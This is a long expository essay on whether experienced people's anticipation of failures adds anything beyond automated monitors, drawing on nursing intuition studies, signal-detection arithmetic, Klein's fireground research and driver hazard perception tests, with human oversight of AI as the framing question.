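# Whether expert human anticipation adds anything that AI oversight can use

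## Expert anticipation and what it would have to add

Expert anticipation is the judgment, by someone who knows a kind of work well, that a situation is about to go wrong, before the failure is visible or any measurement has crossed a threshold. Researchers have looked for it in groups including drivers, nurses and fire commanders. Machines now share much of this monitoring. Hospitals compute risk scores from vital signs, and AI developers use models to check other models' work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act still provides for people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of human oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. Whether human overseers can do that depends partly on whether they notice anything the machines do not.

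*When caring becomes an art*, a study of how nurses learn to read patients, gives an example of such noticing. A newly graduated nurse recalls removing the catheter of a patient who had been lying down for about two hours and wanted to get up to go to the toilet. The patient answered when the nurse spoke, but her eyes were fluttering and she did not seem present. The nurse asked her to sit down again, and the patient fainted as soon as she sat on the bed.

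The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which NHS England endorses, probably would not have caught this. Staff enter a patient's vital signs, and each reading scores more points the further it is from normal. In the scoring bands that *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* reproduces, a breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute scores zero, as does a systolic blood pressure of 111 to 219. The score does not include fluttering eyes. A falling blood pressure would have counted only if someone had measured it at that moment, and the nurse's impression was the only reason to do so. A sensor that tracked the patient's blood pressure continuously might well have raised the alarm first. Stories like this are also selective, because people remember the patient who fainted and don't count the patients whose eyes fluttered but who then walked to the toilet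 without trouble.

The fluttering eyes were a cue, an observable feature of a situation that an expert uses, knowingly or not, to judge what will happen next. This nurse could name the cue, but experts often cannot. Their judgment then rests on tacit knowledge, which shows in a person's performance but which the person cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued in 2009).

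An earlier paper, Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), describes an experiment that resembles expert anticipation on a small scale. The psychologists Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when they saw a shock syllable, but they picked out the wrong syllables when questioned, so they had learned cues they could not report. They could have been taught to identify these cues, since the syllables were plainly visible to anyone who knew which ones mattered. Polanyi compares this with an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, which the experimenters detected by amplifying its electrical trace a million times. An expert's cues may lie anywhere between these two cases, and that affects how much of the expertise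 anyone could transfer to a machine.

An automated monitor is a rule, score, classifier or AI model that tracks a process and raises alerts without a person looking. NEWS2 is a borderline example, because a nurse usually takes the readings, but the step from readings to alert needs no judgment. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) describes other designs. In the Australian system Between the Flags, a single reading outside its limits triggers a response. On a Queensland chart, a score of three may prompt a nurse to repeat the measurements within an hour, and a score of eight requires an emergency call.

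### From cue to rescue

Anticipation can prevent harm only if a cue is present, the expert recognises and reports it, and someone acts. Hospital medicine has a similar scheme, the "chain of prevention", which *The continuum of critical care* lists as staff education, monitoring, recognition, the call for help and an effective response. Gaube and colleagues name five closely overlapping preconditions for the oversight of AI. The relevant information must be available, overseers must detect it and interpret it correctly, they must have the authority and skill to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist.

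An anonymous post on a nursing forum, *A nurse's intuition*, illustrates all four links, though it is not evidence. The nurse became convinced that a baby was unwell. Three colleagues in the room questioned this, but the nurse kept pressing the doctor, who by noon had agreed to stop feeds and allow a drip. The fever came at about four in the afternoon, eight hours into the shift, and a lumbar puncture then pointed to sepsis and meningitis. If the nurse had given way to the colleagues, recognizing the illness early would not have helped the baby.

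The chain can break at any link:

- **The cue.** Some signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. Gaube and colleagues add that some signals from AI systems emerge only in aggregate, so a person who examines one case at a time has nothing to see.
- **Recognition.** People are bad at long stretches of passive watching. On general wards, according to *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, deterioration often goes unnoticed for long periods even though measurable changes in vital signs could in most cases have identified the patient.
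- **The report.** Byrne and colleagues cite a study in which many nurses did not call the rapid response team, the specialists who come to a deteriorating patient, although they were worried and knew that the patient met the criteria. Fear of a wrong call and a poor workplace culture both keep nurses quiet.
- **The action.** Doctors who want objective data may wait for it. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry, and note that without a medical response the chance to intervene early is lost.

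These losses multiply, so if each link independently holds nine times in ten, the whole chain holds about two times in three. A study that measures only recognition, for instance by asking nurses to write down their worries, can therefore overstate what a hospital would gain from those worries.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and its terms apply equally well to people and machines. A warning about a case that later fails is a hit, or catch, and the absence of a warning about such a case is a miss. A warning about a case that would have turned out well is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of failures that draw a warning, and specificity is the share of sound cases that draw none. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct.

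When failures are rare, almost any monitor will have a low positive predictive value, even if its sensitivity is high. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for excluding serious infection in children. A child counts as negative only if four features are all absent: the clinician's gut feeling that something is wrong, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child between one and two and a half. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 children in 10,000 are seriously ill. The rule then flags 97 of them along with 1,287 children who are not, so about 13 in every 14 warnings are false.

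Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, so their sensitivity and false alarm rate depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because each pair has one failing case and one sound one, the AUC doesn't depend on how rare failures are.

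None of these quantities measures what a second watcher would add to the first. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs of some process fail. The monitor catches 80 of the failures and the expert catches 60. The expert also raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 sound runs, causing 495 needless reviews. How much the expert adds depends on how many of those 60 failures the monitor missed.

| Where the expert's 60 catches fall | Extra failures caught | Total caught | Needless reviews per extra catch |
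|---|---|---|---|
| All among the monitor's 80 | 0 | 80 | no extra catches |
| Independent of the monitor's | 12 | 92 | about 41 |
| As many as possible among the monitor's 20 misses | 20 | 100 | about 25 |

The 12 failures in the middle row are 60% of the 20 that the monitor missed. The expert has the same sensitivity and false alarms in all three rows, but adds nothing in one of them. A much weaker expert who caught only the 20 failures that the monitor missed would be worth more than the expert in the middle row. A study that reports only experts' accuracy therefore doesn't show how much they would add to the monitor.

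Assuming independence probably overstates how much the expert adds. Some failures are hard for everybody to catch, and these will be overrepresented among the monitor's misses. If the expert caught only a fifth of the 20 failures the monitor missed, the gain would be 4 failures, with about 124 needless reviews for each. But some of the expert's false alarms will fall on runs that the monitor has already flagged, and those add no extra reviews. The same reviewing time could instead be used to lower the monitor's own threshold until it produced 495 more false alarms. If that caught more than 12 further failures, it would be a better use of the time than adding the expert.

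The argument for redundancy has the same limit, because a backup helps only in cases where the main part fails and the backup does not. *Effect of an automated notification system* proposes automated alerts on wards because rescue otherwise depends on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm, whereas high-reliability industries design their systems so that one failed part does not bring down the whole. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations bring in AI to outdo human experts and then appoint those same experts to oversee it. This is less of a problem if the experts and the system make different mistakes, since an overseer who is less accurate than the system can then still be useful.

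A BMJ study of doctors gives real figures for how many false alarms come with each extra catch. According to the University of Oxford's summary, doctors had judged 3,369 children not to be severely ill, but hospitals later admitted six of them with a serious infection. Acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six, with 44 false alarms, or 22 for each extra catch. That is fewer than the 41 in the worked example, but it rests on two children, and the study compared gut feeling with the doctor's own overall impression, not with a machine. Experience made no difference to the diagnostic power of gut feeling in this study. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found gut feeling to be of limited prognostic value, especially among junior doctors, so the evidence on experience is mixed.

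A larger study shows that a sensible feeling can add nothing. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children who came to English general practices with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. A model predicted that feeling with an AUC of 0.82 from the clinician's years since qualification, five symptoms that parents reported and eight examination findings. The feeling therefore mostly followed signs already on the form. After Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for other factors, it had no association with hospital admission or with a return visit for a worsening illness.

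This result does not settle the question against clinicians. They prescribed more antibiotics and made more referrals when they had a gut feeling, which may have prevented some of the bad outcomes they anticipated, and only 78 children were admitted to hospital. The baseline also relied on clinicians rather than an automated monitor. The strongest predictor of gut feeling was crackling in the chest, which a clinician had to hear through a stethoscope.

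### Three ways an expert could add something

The expert may see information that the monitor lacks. The triggers of worry that Douw and colleagues collected include agitation, pain, a recovery that is not following its expected course, and patients saying that they feel unwell, none of which is a vital sign. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* counts eleven papers in which senior nurses drew on intuition or on knowing the patient to recognise deterioration. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) starts from the possibility that models that use electronic records miss what nurses can see. The expert loses this advantage once the monitor receives the missing information, either from a new sensor or from the expert, as when the infection rule takes gut feeling as one of its inputs.

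Or the expert may have the same information and weigh it better. One trigger in the review by Douw and colleagues is a breathing rate slightly higher than the day before. Suppose a patient goes from 13 breaths a minute to 19. Both readings are in the record, but NEWS2 gives zero points on both days because both fall in the normal band. A nurse who remembers yesterday's reading sees a rise of nearly half. This is the expert's least secure advantage, because a programmer who hears about it can add the trend to the score, and a model with enough past cases may learn it unaided.

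An expert may also point out what a monitor should watch for. Van den Bruel, Bruyninckx and colleagues (2005), in *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection*, interviewed parents and doctors of such children to find diagnostic signs that nobody had yet considered. The expert makes this contribution before the monitoring starts, so they need not be on duty when the next patient arrives. The contribution is easy to undercount, because once the designers have built the sign into the monitor, the monitor catches the cases that only the expert used to catch, and a head-to-head comparison will then show no benefit from the expert.

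## How experts recognise a problem before it is obvious

Much of the research on how experts see trouble coming belongs to naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work under time pressure and uncertainty. The U.S. Army paid for much of it. Its research institute wanted findings that soldiers could use, so in 1985 it began to fund work on decisions more realistic than those studied in laboratories. In 1989 it sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, for more than 30 researchers, whose subjects ranged from weather forecasting to nuclear plant control. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the book that came out of the workshop, lists four features of the decisions studied in this field: conditions keep changing, people react in real time, the goals and tasks are ill-defined, and the people know the work.

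In the opening chapter, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly argue that earlier research had focused mostly on the "decision event", the moment when someone weighs the likely consequences of each option in a fixed set and chooses one. Their examples of real work contain few such moments. A fire commander who finds that a basement fire has climbed a laundry chute to the fourth floor has to work out what is happening, and once he has done that, he often has little left to decide.

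### The fireground study

The psychologist Gary Klein had already studied decisions made at fires. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers about 32 incidents that had challenged them. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, and none had fewer than 12. Each officer first described the incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over the timeline and asked what the officer had seen, heard and known at each point, and what else the officer could have done.

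The researchers coded 156 decision points from these accounts. A decision point was any moment when at least two courses of action were possible, whether or not the officer had noticed more than one. Usually the officers had not, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. The count therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgment, and they did not formally measure how well coders agreed.

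Klein and his co-authors expected the officers to compare just two options at a time, and thought this a radical hypothesis. They were too cautious, because the officers mostly reported thinking of only one option. The table lists separately a fire at an oil pumping station, which was far outside the local crews' experience.

| How the officer settled the decision | Pumping station fire | Other incidents | All |
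|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options deliberately | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) | 18 (12%) |
| Had to invent an option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) | 11 (7%) |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The officers recognised a situation by seeing it as typical of a kind they had met many times, and rarely by recalling one particular fire. The researchers found only three cases in which an officer matched the situation to a specific memory. In one, an officer saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered a different billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Ordinary house fires had merged in the officers' memories into a general pattern.

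The officers at the pumping station had no such pattern. A huge tank had ruptured in midwinter and the oil had ignited. Companies from six small towns spent two days trying to work out what to do, then took the third day off to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. Consultants who had fought fires of that size then saw at once what the crews needed. The comparison is loose because the pumping station decisions were mostly made by groups with hours to spare, but it suggests experts who don't recognise a pattern go back to deliberating as novices do.

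### From recognition to alarm

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the model, an expert notices cues that match a pattern stored from earlier cases. Recognising the pattern gives the expert reasonable goals, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical course of action. If there is time, the expert first imagines carrying out that action. If they foresee no problem, they do it. If they find a flaw, they try to fix it, and if they can't, they move on to the next most typical action.

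One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, which straps on from the front, but she was lying face down and he saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He imagined attaching the harness from behind and decided that it would strain her back. A second standard device had the same problem. He then thought of a ladder belt, which buckles easily from behind, and sent for it. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side. In his mental simulation, he overlooked that ladder belts are sized for firefighters in heavy coats. The woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew below. He realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope.

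The expectations matter most for anticipation. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander aimed his hoses at what he thought was the seat of the fire. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if he was right. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was further inside. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, gives such moments a separate branch of the model. When something violates an expectation, the decision maker stops relying on the pattern and tries to work out what is happening, often by building a story that would explain all the cues.

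Someone who knows what should happen next can notice when it doesn't, even if nothing has visibly failed. Experts also anticipate trouble more simply, by recognising a pattern that predicts it. One fire chief heard a roof giving way, felt bits of plaster falling, and reasoned that some part of a structure is bound to fail after 15 to 20 minutes of fire. He ordered everyone out, and the roof collapsed soon afterwards. A good checklist could include much of what he knew, but a checklist of everything that might fail to happen would be harder to write.

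Only three of the 156 decision points involved a mismatch of this kind, and one of them became the field's best-known story. A captain had taken his crew into the ground floor of a house. The crew sprayed flames shooting up in an adjoining room, but the water made no difference to the heat. The room was unusually hot and also unusually quiet, which the captain noticed because he usually left the ear flaps of his mask open. He ordered his men out without knowing what was wrong. The fire was in the basement, and the floor of the adjoining room then collapsed. The captain was still inside because of a mix-up over a man he believed to be missing, and he escaped through the window.

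The warning sign was the combination of a fire that stayed hot when sprayed with water and made very little noise. Neither cue was decisive alone, because burning houses are hot and a fire that is going out is quiet. The fire was beneath the floor, which kept the water off it and muffled the sound while the heat rose. A simple heat alarm would have been little use, since it would have gone off at every house fire the captain attended. The captain put his decision down to a "sixth sense", and the researchers inferred that the mismatch had been the cue. He had no diagnosis, only the judgment that he and his men should leave. That was enough because leaving would have done little harm if he was wrong, but it would help less in a job where somebody has to know what to repair.

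The captain gave this account ten years after the fire, and it has changed in the retelling. Klein (1998), in *Sources of power*, tells what is evidently the same story, but with a lieutenant in charge, a one-storey house, and the collapse of the floor where the crew had been standing. Both versions include the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect. The explanation depends entirely on these details, and nobody recorded them at the time.

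Another of Klein's cases does have a recording. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Michael Riley, the air-defence officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, became convinced within about five seconds that a new radar blip was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. American A-6 aircraft had been flying back over the same area at the same speed and looked the same on the radar. They differed from the missile mainly in altitude, flying at 2,000 to 3,000 feet while the missile flew at about 1,000. The ship needed some 44 seconds to measure altitude. Riley waited for that reading and then shot down the object, which was a missile.

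Riley later told Klein's team that the blip had seemed to accelerate as it left the coast. The tape showed no acceleration, and he had seen only about two radar sweeps, too few to detect any; he would have needed at least three. Rob Ellis of Britain's Defence Research Agency suggested that clutter from the land had hidden the low-flying missile for longer, so that it first appeared farther out to sea than the aircraft usually did and seemed to have come off the coast very fast. If Ellis is right, Riley was responding to a real cue and described it wrongly. But Riley had also imagined himself in the position of the Iraqi missile crew, and about an hour earlier had warned his own crew to expect an attack. That may have helped him see the missile sooner, but it may equally have made him ready to see one in any odd blip that morning.

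In all these cases, most of the skill lies in reading the scene. Researchers call this situation awareness, and the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next, which is anticipation. The captain seems to have reached a crude form of anticipation without comprehension, since he noticed the heat and the quiet and judged the room dangerous without understanding what they meant.

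### When to trust a feeling that something is wrong

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions turned out to be wrong. He and Klein expected to disagree about experts, but found that they mostly agreed when they wrote their 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". By this definition, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who sees that a friend looks tired. If Simon is right, an intuition can be skilled only when there is something to recognise and the person has had a chance to learn it.

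The first condition is a high-validity environment, meaning one with stable relationships between cues and later events. The cues have to exist, even if the expert can't name them. A burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs, and so does an infant with an infection. A share price probably gives no such signs, because it would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the condition either. In a roughly 15-year study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they do get better at finding favourable bets.

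The second condition is long practice with quick, clear feedback. Becoming a chess master takes an estimated 10,000 hours of practice and 50,000 to 100,000 learned patterns, though most skills take much less.

Kahneman and Klein check this against a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and much weaker at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better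 than hail. So we can certify a nurse's intuition only for particular kinds of events.

The captain in the burning-floor case could have met the second condition without practice at predicting floor collapses, which even an officer with decades of service may rarely see. He needed a firm sense of how a fire normally behaves when water hits it, and he could have learned that at routine fires. So experts may be able to notice rare failures that they have hardly ever seen. But learning which oddities are harmless takes feedback on the oddities themselves, and they are rare too. An expert without that feedback would be sensitive to trouble but would also raise many false alarms.

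Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The medical author Lewis Thomas told of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. The doctor felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid, and was invariably right, because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines it by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they learned. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, and differ systematically in a wicked one. For example, an employer who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have done. If the firm then gives its recruits excellent mentors, the test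 will look better than it is.

Kindness and validity are different properties of a learning environment. Hogarth and colleagues note that people in a kind environment with enough noise can predict worse than they would in some wicked ones. They may be learning the right lesson from a signal that is too weak to be much use.

Acting on a warning tends to make the feedback on it unreliable. Pulling out his crew did not affect the floor, so when it collapsed the captain knew he had been right. But a nurse who calls a doctor to a worrying patient changes what happens to the patient. If the patient stays well, the nurse cannot tell whether treatment prevented a crisis or none was coming, and it would be natural to count the case as a success either way. Experts who can prevent the failures they foresee may therefore get worse feedback than experts who can only escape them.

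Experts' confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they are right. Kahneman learned this early on, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how that candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of evidence fit together, whatever their quality, so a few weak clues that repeat one another can produce a very firm belief. A correct intuition also feels the same as a mistaken one. Experts can be good at noticing that a situation is abnormal and still be bad at telling where their own judgment came from.

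Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and structural engineers, usually decline to judge matters outside their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors. To assess other experts' judgments, Kahneman and Klein advise looking at the environment the experts work in and their history of learning it. A supervisor hearing an expert's concern would do better to ask how often the expert has seen similar cases and learned their outcomes than how certain they feel.

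### The false alarms nobody reports

The fireground study doesn't show how often officers' alarms are right. Klein says of the interviews, "We were asking for their best stories, and they were happy to oblige." Five of the incidents did involve some disappointment in the outcome, and the interview guide invited accounts of mistakes. But as with the nurse's story of the patient who fainted, nobody counted the alarms that came to nothing. Suppose an officer has the uneasy feeling 20 times in a career and the floor gives way once. It might still have been right to act on the feeling every time, but judging that would require a count of all 20.

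In 1988 a false alarm led the American cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner. Its crew had to make the same kind of judgment that Riley got right, and they were on one of the most technologically advanced ships in the Navy. Kahneman and Klein call this a catastrophic failure of expert decision making. Researchers in the field have investigated it in detail, so they don't study only successes. But investigators chose both cases because they were dramatic, so the two cases don't show how often experienced officers judge correctly.

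The way the field defines an expert makes this harder to fix. Researchers usually rely on peers' opinions to decide who is an expert. Klein adds that because the tasks have no single right answer, the experts' own strategies serve as the standard. That is reasonable for describing or teaching those strategies, but researchers who use experts as the standard cannot discover that the experts are wrong.

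People also may not be able to describe their thinking afterwards at all. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who talked while making a decision generally revealed more about how they made it than people who explained themselves later. *When Are Interviews Good Enough?* (2014) also warns that much thinking is automatic and that people perform for an interviewer. Riley's acceleration is a good example of automatic thinking.

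Klein and colleagues anticipated several of these complaints. They cited earlier work in which people reported non-routine events more accurately and completely than routine ones. They pushed the officers to describe deliberate comparisons and probed for other accounts only when that failed, so the officers were probably not just saying what the interviewers hoped to hear. They also argued that picking difficult incidents should have biased the sample towards deliberation and away from recognition. Even so, they offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

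Later studies supported the main hypothesis. In Klein's 1997 survey, recognition accounted for between 50% and 95% of decision points among tank platoon leaders, design engineers, wildland firefighters and military planners. In real air-defence incidents on Navy cruisers, officers compared options less than 5% of the time. Other researchers used flight simulators and military exercises, which rely much less on memory.

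These replies are good evidence that experienced people usually act on recognition. They are little evidence that those people's alarms are accurate, because a study of whether officers compare options need not record how many of their worries were unfounded. *Taking stock of naturalistic decision making* (2001), a review from within the field, lists the quantity and rigour of the field's empirical research among the areas still needing improvement. To find out how accurate the alarms are, researchers would have to show experts and novices the same situations, including many in which nothing goes wrong, and score every response.

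## Hazard perception tests for drivers

Driving researchers have come closest to running that experiment. Road hazards are frequent, easy to film and over within seconds, so researchers can show many people the same hazards and know what happened next. A hazard perception test is a video test that scores how early a person responds to a developing road hazard. Learner drivers in Britain have had to pass one since November 2002, and by 2019 they were taking it more than 100,000 times a month, according to *Development of a Cross-Cultural Hazard Perception Test* (Ventsislavova Petrova, 2019). These tests are probably the most developed attempt to measure anticipation in any kind of work.

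### How the British test works

Candidates watch 14 clips of everyday road scenes from the driver's seat and click a mouse when they spot a developing hazard. The government's guide, *Theory test*, defines a developing hazard as something that would cause the driver to take action, such as changing speed or direction. A car parked at the roadside doesn't count until its indicator starts to flash and it begins to move away. One clip has two developing hazards and the other 13 have one each. Each hazard is worth up to 5 points, so the maximum is 75, and the pass mark is 44.

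Each hazard has a scoring window, and the points depend on when in that window the driver clicks. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, illustrate this with a clip in which an emergency vehicle approaches a narrow bridge from the other side. The window opens at the frame where the blue lights and the bridge are just visible, and closes once the vehicle is at the bridge and the conflict is obvious. The official test divides the window into fifths. If this window lasted five seconds, a click in the first second would earn 5 points, a click in the next second 4, and so on down to 1. A driver who clicked half a second after the window opened would get 5 points, while one who waited two and a half seconds to see whether the vehicle would stop would get 3. A click outside the window earns nothing. A candidate who clicked in the middle fifth for all fifteen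 hazards would score 45 and just pass.

Candidates lose no points for clicking at the wrong thing, although they score nothing if they click continuously or in a pattern. Every clip also contains at least one hazard. The official test therefore rewards spotting hazards early but hardly measures false alarms. A candidate who clicked at every pedestrian near a kerb might do quite well, as long as the clicking didn't look like cheating.

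The scoring window can also produce wrong scores for individual clicks. Ventsislavova Petrova describes a driver who notices subtle signs that a pedestrian might step out and clicks before the window opens. The test counts that click as a miss, although it is meant to measure that kind of anticipation. Another driver clicks in response to an irrelevant car ahead and gets a high score because the window happens to be open. Drivers who click too early can still score by clicking again. In their February 2026 *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* for the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, Raftery and Wundersitz report that researchers who looked for harm from early clicks found none in the tests they studied.

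### Seeing a hazard and being willing to call it one

Suppose two drivers notice a woman on the pavement turning towards a crossing at the same moment. One clicks at once. The other thinks she will probably wait, and clicks only when she steps into the road. The test gives them different scores because they have different thresholds for calling something a hazard. Reaction time therefore depends on both a driver's skill at noticing and their willingness to report a hazard. If the test doesn't penalise false alarms, a driver with a low threshold can appear more skilled than they are.

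In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, Crundall (2016) tried to separate the two groups with a hazard prediction test. People watch a clip that cuts out just before the hazard, then say what happens next. They don't have to decide whether the event is dangerous enough to report. The screen has to go black at the cut, because when researchers froze the last frame instead, novices could take their time searching it and experienced drivers no longer did better.

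In Crundall's first experiment, 30 students watched 30 clips with an upcoming hazard and 10 without, which he included to discourage guessing. They had to name the source of the hazard, say where it was, and predict what it would do. Experienced drivers scored 77.8% and novices 54.1%, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations. This is a surprisingly large difference, because the experienced drivers had held their licences for only 3.7 years on average and the novices for 2.1. A follow-up with 42 students found a smaller gap in scores, 79.9% against 69.5%, even though the groups differed more in experience (6.4 years against 1.8). Its statistics imply a difference of about one standard deviation, which is probably the safer estimate, though it comes from a small group of students.

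The follow-up also varied when the screen went black. People scored 88.1% when the clip ran until just before the hazard, 79.1% when it stopped about 0.8 seconds earlier, and 56.9% when it stopped about 1.25 seconds earlier, so most of the useful information arrived in the last second or so. Their confidence fell much less, from 4.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. People in these experiments did anticipate hazards, but much less far ahead than a nurse who worries hours before a fever.

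Ventsislavova Petrova's thesis has some of the best evidence that drivers' thresholds for calling something a hazard matter. She gave drivers in China, Spain and the UK a reaction-time test with clips from all three countries. Scores differed by country but not by experience, and British drivers were the fastest and most accurate. When other drivers predicted what would happen next in the same clips, the differences between countries shrank and experienced drivers scored higher than less experienced ones. This suggests that drivers in the three countries had foreseen much the same events in the first test but disagreed about which were hazardous enough to click on.

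Raftery and Wundersitz are more cautious, since nobody had validated that reaction-time test beforehand and it may have been a poor one. They also describe a 2021 study in which Crundall and other colleagues used a ten-minute animated drive with ten hazards. The reaction-time and prediction versions both separated novices from experienced drivers, and the effect was larger for reaction time. Some hazards seemed to suit one format and some the other, so the prediction test, though a cleaner measure of foresight, is not always more sensitive.

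### Choosing the clips

Wetton and colleagues proposed five design principles in 2011, which Raftery and Wundersitz use as their starting point. A test should measure only hazard perception. It should separate people by that skill rather than by how fast they press a button, so the clips need enough early cues for a skilled driver to anticipate the hazard. The scenes should be genuine driving situations. The instructions should define a hazard unambiguously, and the scoring should detect inappropriate responses and cheating.

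The requirement for early cues, which researchers call precursors, matters most for anticipation. If a child runs out from behind a van with no earlier sign, the clip tests reflexes, and decades of driving would give little advantage. Staged scenes risk the same problem, because whoever stages them may leave out a precursor that experienced drivers use without knowing it. This may matter less than Wetton and colleagues feared. *Road user hazard perception tests*, a review of 49 studies by Moran, Bennett and Prabhakharan, found that staged footage separated groups of road users as well as unstaged footage did.

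A recent Czech project shows how much selection goes into a test. For *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context* (2026), Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues recorded about 17 hours of ordinary driving and found 79 hazardous scenes. They shortlisted 37, discussed them with nine experts, piloted 31, and kept 18 for each of two tests, one based on reaction time and one on prediction. In one scene, a truck on a motorway signals and starts to merge into the driver's lane. The prediction version goes black after the indicator's second flash. Only 12 clips were suitable for both tests, partly because some hazards develop too abruptly to have a useful precursor.

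This filtering makes the test better but less like real driving. The footage had a hazardous scene roughly every 13 minutes, while the piloted reaction-time clips averaged 45 seconds and each contained one. Drivers taking the test know that something is about to happen, which they don't on a quiet road. Designers also tend to drop hazards that many experienced drivers miss. Raftery and Wundersitz mention a typical rule of keeping only those that 85% of experienced drivers identify. A high score for experienced drivers therefore doesn't show what share of real hazards they would foresee.

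Designers also often choose clips because experienced drivers did better on them in a pilot. The Czech team did this and then tested new people, so the advantage it found isn't just chance variation in the pilot. But the team picked the hazards partly because experienced drivers had done better on them, so the gap could be a good deal smaller on a random sample of hazards.

### How much better experienced drivers are

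Britain replaced its filmed clips with computer-generated ones from 2015. A decade later, Helman and colleagues were the first to check whether experienced drivers did better on the new versions. They compared 105 drivers who had held a licence for at least ten years with 73 learners, 59% of whom had never driven on a road. The participants watched 16 official clips containing 18 hazards. The researchers scored each click by the percentage of the window still remaining, rather than by which fifth of the window it fell in.

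Experienced drivers averaged 55.6 out of 100 and learners 48.3, a statistically significant but small difference. The gap of 7.3 points is 7.3% of a window, or a little over a third of a second if the window lasts five seconds. The study's statistics imply an AUC of about 0.60, so a randomly chosen experienced driver would outscore a randomly chosen learner about 60% of the time. The two groups were almost equally likely to click inside the window (86% for experienced drivers and 84% for learners), so experienced drivers mostly saw the same hazards slightly sooner.

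This may understate the value of experience, because learners in Britain prepare for the test and many experienced drivers qualified before it existed. Helman and colleagues checked for this by comparing experienced drivers who had qualified before and after 2003. They found no significant difference, but the sample was small and the earlier group had also been driving for longer. Learners did better than experienced drivers on two of the 18 hazards. One scene had an unusual combination of elements that learners might have recognised from training materials, but the other was commonplace, and the researchers could not explain why learners did better on it.

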